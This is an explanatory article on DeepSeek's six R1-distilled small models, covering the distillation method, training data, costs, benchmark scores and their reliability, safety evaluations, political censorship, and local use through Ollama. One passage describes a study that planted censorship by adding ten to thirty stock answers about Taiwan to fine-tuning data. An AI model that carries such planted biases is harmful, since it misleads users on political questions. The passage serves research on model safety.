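# The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models: six small reasoning models, their local use and the debate over open weights

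## What the six distilled models are and how they were made

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word is. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, often in thousands of words of attempts, checks and fresh starts. This working, called the reasoning trace, makes it far better at mathematics and programming than a model that answers straight away. On the same day the company released six much smaller models that produce the same kind of working. DeepSeek (2025) described them in its release note as a "bonus", but many people who wanted to run R1 on their own computers could use only these smaller models.

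A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Full R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of one), a design called a mixture of experts. The six small models have from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. All seven models have open weights, meaning that DeepSeek published their parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter the models.

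DeepSeek has since moved on to its V4 series, but the January 2025 models are unusually well documented. The company described its methods first in a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and then more fully in the supplement to the version that *Nature* published, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

### Six starting points

DeepSeek made the six models by further training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, which were already published. Every distilled model's name begins with "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-", and the table lists the rest of each name.

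| Starting model | Distilled model | Learning rate at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen-1.5B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen-7B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen-14B | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen-32B | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-70B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

(The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters.)

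The starting models differ in training as well as size. The two smallest Qwen models already specialized in mathematics. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), the Qwen team had used a 72-billion-parameter model to write additional mathematical training text for that series, so these two had learned from a larger model's output before DeepSeek trained them. Comparing the 7B and 8B distilled models, for example, therefore also means comparing a mathematics specialist with a generalist. The 70B model started from an "Instruct" version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, whereas the other five started from base models, which do little more than continue a text.

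### What distillation means here

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one token. A developer can train the student on all of these probabilities or only on the chosen tokens.

The older method uses the probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that much of what a classifier has learned lies in how it ranks the wrong answers. An image classifier will hardly ever take a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more probable than taking it for a carrot. They trained a small network to match these "soft targets". To stop the tiny probabilities from vanishing, they flattened the distribution with a temperature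 T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for option i, and a larger T brings the probabilities closer together. On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training data. After one bias term was corrected, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for the other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like.

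Applied to a language model, this method gives the following loss (the quantity that training tries to make small):

whole-distribution loss = − Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) · log p(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The question is x and the text so far is y₁…yₜ₋₁. The teacher's probability for a token is q, the student's is p, and the inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. DeepSeek used something plainer, the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on example questions and answers:

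text loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The student's loss is the negative log-probability it assigns to each token the teacher generated, summed over the text. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.7, "therefore" 0.2 and "hence" 0.1, and the sampled token is "therefore". If the student gives "therefore" a probability of 0.25, its loss at that step is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and training raises that probability. This loss uses only the sampled token, so it carries no information about the teacher's higher probability for "so", whereas the whole-distribution loss would use all three probabilities.

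Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced training on a teacher's finished text for machine translation. They had the teacher translate the training sentences, kept its highest-scoring translation of each, and trained the student on the results as if they were ordinary data. They also noted that one could draw random samples from the teacher instead. The average text loss over many such samples equals the loss against the teacher's full distribution over complete texts. Training on sampled text therefore still conveys the teacher's preferences, but with a lot of noise, because each sample is only one draw from that distribution.

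One good reason to accept the noise is that the teacher and the students do not share a vocabulary. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens plus 22 control tokens, and *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) gives 128,256 for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's models use yet another tokenizer. The same sentence breaks at different places in each, and the models' lists of probabilities have different lengths and refer to different strings. Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* that standard distribution matching is undefined in that situation.

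Training on the teacher's text avoids this problem because the student's tokenizer splits each trace into the student's own tokens, which are the yₜ in the formula. One set of traces can therefore train both Qwen and Llama models. Singh and colleagues class this as a workaround and list loss of information among the weaknesses of such workarounds. They instead convert the teacher's predictions into probabilities for single bytes, which all tokenizers have in common, while *CSD* (2026) matches stretches of tokens that spell the same text. Neither approach has solved the problem, and Singh and colleagues found no method, including their own, that improved results on every benchmark.

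The text loss also requires only the teacher's written output, so anyone with a collection of R1's answers can run the same training without the access DeepSeek had to the model's internals.

A known weakness of the method is that the student is trained only to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it must continue its own. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that a wrong step can put the student in a position that the teacher's solution never reached, where its training gave it no guidance. In the worst case, the harm from small imitation errors grows with the square of the text's length, and these texts run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek's six students learned only from fixed traces. In on-policy distillation, the later technique that Song and Zheng survey, the student writes first and the teacher comments on what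 it wrote.

### Where the 800,000 samples came from

DeepSeek made the training set for the six distilled models partway through R1's own training, which had four stages.

1. DeepSeek took its existing model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has the same 671 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on a few thousand long reasoning traces. The source of many of these was R1-Zero, an earlier experiment that had learned to reason without any example solutions but wrote in a hard-to-read mixture of languages. Human annotators and a second model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote its traces in a conversational first person.
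2. The resulting model went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards its good attempts. At this stage the problems were mostly ones with checkable answers.
3. DeepSeek used the model from stage 2 to produce a large set of worked solutions, added general material, went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it afresh on the whole collection.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning followed, on prompts of every kind, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as for correct reasoning. The result was full R1.

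The data collected in stage 3 is the students' training set. For each reasoning question, DeepSeek sampled several answers from the stage-2 model and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. It checked answers with rules where possible and otherwise used DeepSeek-V3 to compare them with a reference solution. DeepSeek also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because people found them hard to read. About 600,000 samples remained.

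The filter removes the teacher's failed attempts, so the students learn from examples that are correct more often than the teacher's unfiltered output. The check is coarse, though, because a rule that compares only final answers will pass a solution that contains a mistake midway but still reaches the right number.

The other 200,000 or so samples cover writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek reused much of this material from the training of DeepSeek-V3 and added software tasks such as program repair and web-page design. For some prompts it had DeepSeek-V3 write out a train of thought before the answer, but not for greetings like "hello".

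DeepSeek published the exact composition. The last two columns below follow from its counts and averages.

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |
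| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% | 100% |

Mathematics makes up about half of the training samples. The training loss is computed over tokens, however, and mathematics and code together account for 92% of those. General samples are more than a fifth of the set but only 6% of its tokens, because they are short. Nearly all the samples consist of one question and one answer. DeepSeek says this may limit R1 in longer conversations, and it gave the distilled models no other training.

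DeepSeek then trained each starting model on the set two to three times, with 64 samples per step, for a total of between 25,000 and 38,000 steps. It allowed texts of up to 32,768 tokens and gradually lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its initial value. According to the model card, as reposted by the fine-tuning software maker Unsloth, DeepSeek also slightly changed the models' configurations and tokenizers. It did not use reinforcement learning. DeepSeek wrote that adding it "could substantially boost model performance" but left that to other researchers, since the aim was to show what distillation achieves by itself.

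### A teacher that was not yet R1

DeepSeek's own summaries describe the six models as distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using samples that R1 generated. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives a more detailed and slightly different account. The reasoning samples came from the checkpoint (a saved intermediate state) at the end of stage 2, before the full R1 existed, and much of the general material came from DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. The model card also uses the phrase "curated with DeepSeek-R1", which is closer to what happened if "DeepSeek-R1" means the whole project.

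DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to train full R1 in stage 3. As with the six students, it fine-tuned an existing model on them for two to three passes. It calls the result R1-Dev3. The students were therefore trained on data that predates the finished R1. Apart from size and starting model, they differ from full R1 because they did not go through stage 4, a further round of reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, that round mainly improved how well R1 follows instructions and how much people like its answers.

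### What it cost

A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for training a model as 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training software calculates the correction. One pass over the students' training data, 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, is about 4.3 billion tokens, though the students' tokenizers would give slightly different counts.

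Training the 1.5B model takes 6 × 1.5 billion × 4.3 billion, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁹, operations per pass, so two to three passes take roughly 10²⁰. The same number of passes takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations for the 32B model and between 3.6 × 10²¹ and 5.4 × 10²¹ for the 70B model.

DeepSeek's published cost table doesn't include this work, so the figures here are a guess based on the rule. They assume that one data-centre GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, around 40% of the peak speed of the H800 chips DeepSeek used, and rents for $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumes. On those assumptions, the 70B model took about 2,500 to 3,800 GPU hours and cost $5,000 to $7,500, while the 1.5B model cost less than $200. All six together cost about $10,000 to $14,000. The real total could easily be 50% higher, because long texts add work that isn't counted in the rule and no large training run is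 perfectly efficient.

The table does list 5,000 GPU hours, or about $10,000, for creating the data, which is a little over a cent per sample. The total also fits well with DeepSeek's public prices. At launch, a million tokens of R1's output cost $2.19, so an outsider could have bought 4.3 billion tokens for about $9,400, not counting answers the filter would reject.

These sums leave out almost all the work that the distilled models depended on. The same table lists $202,000 for R1-Zero and $82,000 for training R1, for a total of $294,000 with the data included. That total excludes the annotators' pay, the preparatory experiments run on other hardware with smaller models, and the earlier training of DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule, with 37 billion parameters active per token, training DeepSeek-V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, at least 600 times as many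 as distilling the largest of the six models.

The students' starting models also took a lot of computation to train. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts Qwen2.5's training data at 18 trillion tokens. If the 14B and 32B models each went through all of it, Alibaba had already used between 1,400 and 2,100 times as many operations to train them as DeepSeek used to distill them. The $10,000 for data and the similar sum for training cover only the last step, for a developer who already has a strong teacher to copy and a capable student to train.

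## What the small models gained from R1 and what they did not

People who say that the six small models inherited R1's reasoning may mean its test scores, its way of working through problems, its knowledge, or its trained behavior, such as refusing harmful requests. The small models came closest to R1 in test scores, which are also the best documented of the four.

### Test scores

DeepSeek tested the distilled models on several benchmarks, including the three below. AIME 2024 is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems, here from August 2024 to January 2025. The scores come from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. The last row shows OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without writing out long reasoning first.

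| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Full R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

All the figures are pass@1, the average share of single attempts that are correct. For each question, DeepSeek sampled k answers and computed

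pass@1 = (1/k) Σᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It then averaged over the questions. It used 64 answers per question for AIME and GPQA and 8 for LiveCodeBench, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens for each. It sampled with some randomness because reasoning models that always pick the likeliest token tend to repeat themselves.

The 32B student reached 91% of full R1's score on AIME and 87% on the other two tests. It has about a twentieth of R1's parameters, although it uses nearly as many for each token. Taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised the students' AIME scores further, from 28.9 to 52.7 for the 1.5B model and to 86.7 for the 70B model. DeepSeek reports the same 86.7 for full R1 with voting. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results now matter mainly as evidence about distillation.

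### Noise and leaked questions

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models repeatedly and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model. Moving the 7B student to a different computer cluster changed its AIME score by up to 6 points. DeepSeek made 64 attempts per problem, which averages out most of the variation between runs, and the re-test scores of 28.7 for the 1.5B student and 52.3 for the 7B were close to DeepSeek's figures.

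More attempts at each problem do not remove the error that comes from having only 30 problems, though. For a model that scores around 70, that standard error can be as large as √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30), or about 8 points. The 32B student leads the 70B by 2.6 points, which is less than one problem and no reason to think it is better at math. Full R1 leads the 32B student by only about two problems on AIME, but it is also around nine points ahead on both of the other tests, so that ranking is fairly reliable.

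Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, treat a reasoning score as a property of the whole test set-up, including the prompt, the sampling settings and the token limit. On that view, the 32B model's score of 72.6 applies to DeepSeek's test conditions, and a user with a shorter token limit should expect a lower score.

The Qwen starting models may also have already seen some of the test questions, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, months after AIME 2024. DeepSeek took its mathematics training problems only from competitions before 2023 and removed texts that shared a ten-token sequence with a test question, but it acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that this kind of filter misses paraphrases. DeepSeek also could not clean the data that Alibaba had used earlier.

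The results for the two Llama students partly answer this. Meta trained their starting models on its own data, yet the 8B Llama student scored 50.4 on AIME, not far behind the 7B Qwen student, and the 70B Llama student nearly matched the 32B Qwen student. A leak only in Qwen's training data therefore can't explain most of the students' performance, though it could account for a few points of the Qwen models' scores. The Llama results also don't rule out a leak in Meta's data or in the 800,000 samples used to train all six students.

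AIME 2025 is a better check because it took place in February 2025, after the students' release. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the two smallest Qwen students and their starting models on the 2024 and 2025 problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| 1.5B student | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| 7B student | 52.3 | 39.0 |

Every model did worse on the newer problems, either because those problems were harder or because the older ones had leaked. But the gain from distillation hardly changed. The smaller model gained about 17 points in both years, and the larger one gained 32 points in the first year and 30 in the second. Even if the starting models had memorized older problems, the improvement carried over to problems written after DeepSeek trained the distilled models.

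### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the starting model of the 32B student, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. In each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million attempts. The resulting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, scored 47.0 on AIME, 55.0 on GPQA Diamond and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench. These scores are about level with those of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, and far below the distilled model's 72.6, 62.1 and 57.2.

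This is good evidence that a developer with access to a strong teacher model's answers makes better use of a limited budget by copying them. But the distilled model benefited from reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already done on a model twenty times the size, so the comparison is not between two independent ways of creating the ability. Similar training had turned the large base model into R1-Zero, raising its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

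The experiment also covers only one recipe on one starting model. In earlier attempts with a 7B and a 16B model, DeepSeek found that answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. But when it trained the mathematics model Qwen2-Math-7B with reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 22.3 on AIME 2024, against 7.9 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Alibaba had released the starting model before the first public reasoning model appeared, so it is unlikely to have learned this kind of reasoning from other models' traces. Small models can therefore gain from reinforcement learning alone, and 47.0 is not necessarily the limit for 32B models trained this way.

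Developers can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning. Many researchers applied reinforcement learning to the 1.5B student, which takes the least compute to train. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested nine of these models and found that most were no better than the original student. Two of them were trained mainly to give shorter answers. The clear exception was DeepScaleR, which rose from 28.7 to 37.0 on AIME 2024 and from 22.3 to 30.3 on AIME 2025. Its advantage on the 2024 problems almost disappeared when each model had ten attempts at every question. The extra training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

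Others tried to reproduce the distillation itself with public data. Open-R1, a project of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenThoughts, a collaboration that makes the OpenThinker models, both published collections of reasoning traces and trained 7B Qwen models on them. Within months, OpenThinker2 matched DeepSeek's 7B student on AIME 2024, the best-known test, scoring 53.0 against 52.3 in the same re-test. The first OpenThinker scored 30.5 and Open-R1's model 48.3. OpenThinker2 also scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's model on AIME 2025, with 41.0 against 39.0, but much lower on OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems, with 46.9 against 67.3. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that its makers had fitted the data too closely to the tests they reported.

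### Habits of working

R1 often questions and rechecks its own steps in its reasoning traces. DeepSeek found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The distilled models did not go through reinforcement learning themselves, but they were trained on the output of a model that had.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for these habits in five of the students. They gave 100 varied tasks to the students and to five ordinary Qwen and Llama models, then had GPT-4o label each sentence of the answers by its function. The students averaged 27.6 sentences per answer, against 14.4 for the ordinary models. A larger share of the students' sentences expressed uncertainty, switched approaches or tried an example, and a smaller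 share brought in outside knowledge. The basic steps of restating the task and making deductions took up similar shares in both groups.

They then looked inside the 14B, 8B and 1.5B students. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. For each habit, the researchers averaged the activations around the passages that showed it and subtracted the average over the whole dataset:

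u = mean activation where the habit occurs − mean activation overall

The result, u, is a steering vector, which is a direction in the space of activations. The researchers computed the vectors from answers to 500 tasks and chose the layer where each had the most effect on the next token. For backtracking, this was layer 12 in the 8B model and layer 29 in the 14B. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector while the model wrote made it change course more often, and subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. Vectors for uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way.

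So internal directions control when the distilled models turn back, which goes beyond simply adding "wait" to their answers, and these directions work similarly in models from two families. It is less clear whether distillation created them, because Venhoff and colleagues did not look for them in the starting models, which may already have had a weaker form. They also measured how often the habits appeared, not whether the answers improved. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that long answers were wrong more often than short ones, even when the model had finished within the token limit, though harder problems probably account for part of that.

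### Knowledge

Knowledge seems to have passed to the students much less readily. The 1.5B student beats GPT-4o on AIME and on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, where it scored 83.9 against 74.6. But on GPQA Diamond it scored 33.8, which is 16 points below GPT-4o and not far above the 25 that guessing among four options would give. The 70B student scored 65.2 on GPQA Diamond, about 31 points more than the 1.5B student, while the gap between them on MATH-500 is only about 11 points.

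A likely reason is that a competition problem contains most of what a solver needs, while a chemistry question often depends on facts the model must have stored. A small model can store fewer facts, and only about 1% of the training samples were about science. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 1.5B student is also weak at programming, which made up a quarter of the samples. That student also started from a model specialized in mathematics, so some of the imbalance existed before DeepSeek trained it. GPQA tests reasoning as well as recall, and DeepSeek published no test of factual recall alone for the students.

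In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a general 7B Qwen model on just 1,000 worked solutions, as the baseline for a study of censorship. Its GPQA Diamond score rose from 33.8% to 41.9%. A thousand examples can't teach much physics or biology, so the model was probably making better use of what it already knew. The same may be true of the six distilled models. If so, the size and training of the starting model limited what each could do.

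### Refusing harmful requests

The 70B student is the best case for studying safety because its starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, was the only one of the six that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the student with Llama 3.3 70B and full R1, using GPT-4o to judge whether each response was safe. The table shows the percentage of safe responses on three of the paper's tests.

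| Test | Prompts | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B student | Full R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench (harmful requests of many kinds) | 5,694 | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 500 | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |

The student did worse than its starting model on all three, most of all on the code interpreter. Within AirBench, it was more than 20 points worse on categories such as security risks but 11 points better on hate and toxicity. It was also no more willing to answer harmless questions, fully answering 94.8% of a set of safe but suspicious-sounding prompts, against 96.8% for Llama.

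Safety results in Chinese were more mixed. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom compared each of the six distilled models with the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen or Llama model it was built from. On average, the distilled models recognized risky content (74.0% against 76.2%) and refused risky questions (59.4% against 60.7%) slightly less often, but gave fewer harmful replies (3.1% against 5.6%). All six were worse at recognizing discrimination.

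Five of the six started from base models, not from the instruction-tuned versions in this comparison. These five began with little or no safety training but ended up refusing almost as often as the instruction-tuned models, which suggests that they learned much of their safe behavior during distillation. The general samples from DeepSeek-V3 are a plausible source. The 70B did start from the instruction-tuned model it is compared with, Llama 3.3, and its results in Chinese contradict the pattern Zhou and colleagues found. It refused slightly more often than Llama 3.3, and its rate of harmful replies was 3.5%, down from 6.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese text and that the distillation data made up for this. Whether distillation made the 70B less safe therefore depends on the language and the kind of request.

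The students' weaknesses may stem partly from missing the final stage of R1's training, but that may not be the only cause, or even the main one. The safety rewards in that stage came from a scoring model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Missing this stage can't explain why the 70B student lost caution that Llama 3.3 already had. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reduced that caution, as earlier research had found with other models. Full R1 did go through the final stage, and it was still less safe than the student on cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues also made the students safer without any reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned them on about 50,000 examples, a mixture of safety instructions and reasoning, and the average refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9% with little loss in reasoning. This suggests that the content of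 the training samples is at least part of the problem.

### Political censorship

Full R1 avoids many questions about Chinese politics, even when run locally. It typically skips its reasoning and gives a stock answer praising the Chinese government's position, or less often refuses outright. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that trigger this behaviour, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, after removing any that other companies' models also treated as unsafe. Given the same prompts, the six distilled models each censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of their replies, or 15 to 30 prompts. DeepSeek-V3, the source of much of their general training material, censored 13.4%.

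The small models could easily have learned to censor. In a separate experiment, Naseh and colleagues added stock answers about Taiwan to the 1,000 worked solutions they used for the 7B Qwen model. After ten such answers, the model censored its responses to 82% of new questions about Taiwan. Thirty raised this to 95.5%, and the model's mathematics and science scores changed little. The 800,000 samples therefore probably contained very few such answers. Perhaps DeepSeek added most of R1's censorship in the final stage, after collecting the small models' training data, or perhaps political questions seldom came up in samples that were mostly mathematics and code.

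Other evidence is mixed. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) fits the finding. On political questions, the 8B Llama student scored 0.79 for staying on topic, close to Anthropic's Claude models, while full R1 scored 0.60. But *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study that found much more censorship in the Qwen students than its own audit found in full R1. The audit found outright censorship for 12 of 646 sensitive topics, but it counted only error messages and empty replies, so R1's stock answers would not have been included. It also found that R1's final answers often left out sensitive points raised in its reasoning. Naseh and colleagues did not check the students for such omissions and tested them only in English, so their very low figures apply only to open censorship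 in that language.

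## Local use and the confusion with full R1

Anyone could download the six distilled models in January 2025, but running them required separate software. Many people used Ollama, a free program that fetches a model from an online library and opens a chat with it after a single command. The lecture slides *DeepSeek 私有化部署和一体机* (韩, 王 and colleagues, 2025), on installing DeepSeek's models privately, explain that Ollama uses a computer's graphics processor if it finds one and the ordinary processor if not. The model runs entirely on the user's machine, so it keeps working when DeepSeek's servers are overloaded, as they often were in early 2025.

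### Fitting a model into memory

To run at a reasonable speed, a model needs all its parameters in memory. The space they take up is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB of memory, more than most home computers have. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which somewhat reduces accuracy. At 4 bits, the same model needs only 16 GB.

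Ollama's 4-bit file for the 32B student is 20 GB, compared with the 16 GB that 32 billion parameters would take at exactly 4 bits each. Part of the difference is that the model has more than 32 billion parameters. *在 Ollama 上测试 Deepseek-R1* (2025) lists its 16-bit file at 66 GB, which works out at 33 billion. The rest comes from the file format, which also stores scaling factors for small groups of parameters and keeps some parameters at higher precision. The file averages 20 × 8 / 33, or about 4.8 bits per parameter.

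The table shows the default download for each size, as Ollama lists it. The older 8b figure comes from *在 Ollama 上测试 Deepseek-R1*.

| Ollama name | Model | Download |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-r1:1.5b | Qwen-1.5B student | 1.1 GB |
| deepseek-r1:7b | Qwen-7B student | 4.7 GB |
| deepseek-r1:8b, until May 2025 | Llama-8B student | 4.9 GB |
| deepseek-r1:8b, since May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 5.2 GB |
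| deepseek-r1:14b | Qwen-14B student | 9.0 GB |
| deepseek-r1:32b | Qwen-32B student | 20 GB |
| deepseek-r1:70b | Llama-70B student | 43 GB |
| deepseek-r1:671b | Full R1, later its May 2025 update | 404 GB |

A conversation takes up more memory with every token, and reasoning traces are long. 韩 and colleagues recommend a 24 GB graphics card for the 32B model, which leaves about 4 GB for the conversation. They consider the 70B the worst value of the six because it performs about as well as the 32B at twice the cost.

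Full R1 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the software needs access to all 671 billion. *A Note on DeepSeek R1* describes running the 4-bit version on a workstation with four high-end graphics cards and 384 GB of ordinary memory. It wrote two to four tokens a second, slowing to one or two in long texts. At the slower speed, a trace of 5,355 tokens, the average length of the distilled models' training samples, would take between 45 and 90 minutes. Unsloth later compressed the May 2025 update of R1 to 162 GB, less than 2 bits per parameter, but that is still far too big for an ordinary PC.

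On release day, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* that a Mac with 64 GB of memory could handle models of up to about 50 GB. Full R1 was too large, so Willison tried the 8B distilled model and, the next day, a 34 GB version of the 70B distilled model.

### One label for seven models

In Ollama, the part of a model's name after the colon is a tag that selects a version. DeepSeek called one of its models "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B", and Ollama shortened this to "deepseek-r1:14b". The short name leaves out "Distill" and "Qwen", so R1 appears to be one model in seven sizes, just as Meta's Llama 3.1 comes in three. Willison called the naming confusing as soon as it appeared.

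At first the label did not include the full R1. On 20 January 2025 a discussion titled *Official DeepSeek R1 Now on Ollama* (2025) began on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The user ipsum2 objected that the title was wrong because Ollama offered only the distilled Llama and Qwen models. Replying for Ollama, mchiang apologized and said the company had needed extra time to check the 671-billion-parameter model. In another reply, mchiang said the model was available and would need more than 400 GB of memory.

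In Ollama, the command "ollama run deepseek-r1" fetched a small distilled model by default, not full R1. On Ollama's later list, that default is the 8b model. To get full R1, the user had to add ":671b" to the model name.

In May 2025 the 8b tag changed. DeepSeek had updated R1 to R1-0528 and made one new small model with it, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. According to LM Studio's *DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B* (2025), DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen3 8B Base on reasoning traces from R1-0528. This was the same basic method as in January, with a newer teacher and a different starting model. Ollama put both new models under its existing deepseek-r1 label. Willison pointed out in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528* that "deepseek-r1:8b" had fetched the Llama student a week earlier and now fetched the Qwen3 model.

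Willison recommended a longer tag, "8b-0528-qwen3-q8_0", which names the update, the starting model and the quantization. Willison's account needed a correction because the short tag fetched the 4-bit file, while Willison had been running the 8-bit one.

Ollama doesn't replace a model that a user has already downloaded. Its page told people with an older version to run "ollama pull" to update it. In June 2025, two people typing "ollama run deepseek-r1:8b" could therefore have been using different models, depending on when each had last downloaded the file.

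LM Studio, a similar program, also uses the label for small models. Its *DeepSeek-R1* page wrongly describes them as Qwen3 and Llama models distilled from R1-0528. The only small model DeepSeek released with that update was based on Qwen3, and the Llama models were trained on the January data.

### Which of these models is R1?

None of the small models is R1 in the sense of having its weights. The two Llama-based models contain Meta's parameters as DeepSeek adjusted them, and Ollama lists the newer 8b as a "qwen3" model with 8.19 billion parameters. Only the 671b tag downloads R1's own weights, and since the update these have been different from the ones DeepSeek published in January.

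The case for calling the distilled Llama models R1 is stronger if the criterion is training data, because DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the same samples. The case for calling the newer 8b model the January R1 is weaker, because it learned from the updated model's reasoning traces. But this criterion is too broad. The OpenThinker models also learned from R1's traces, and Ollama lists them under their own name.

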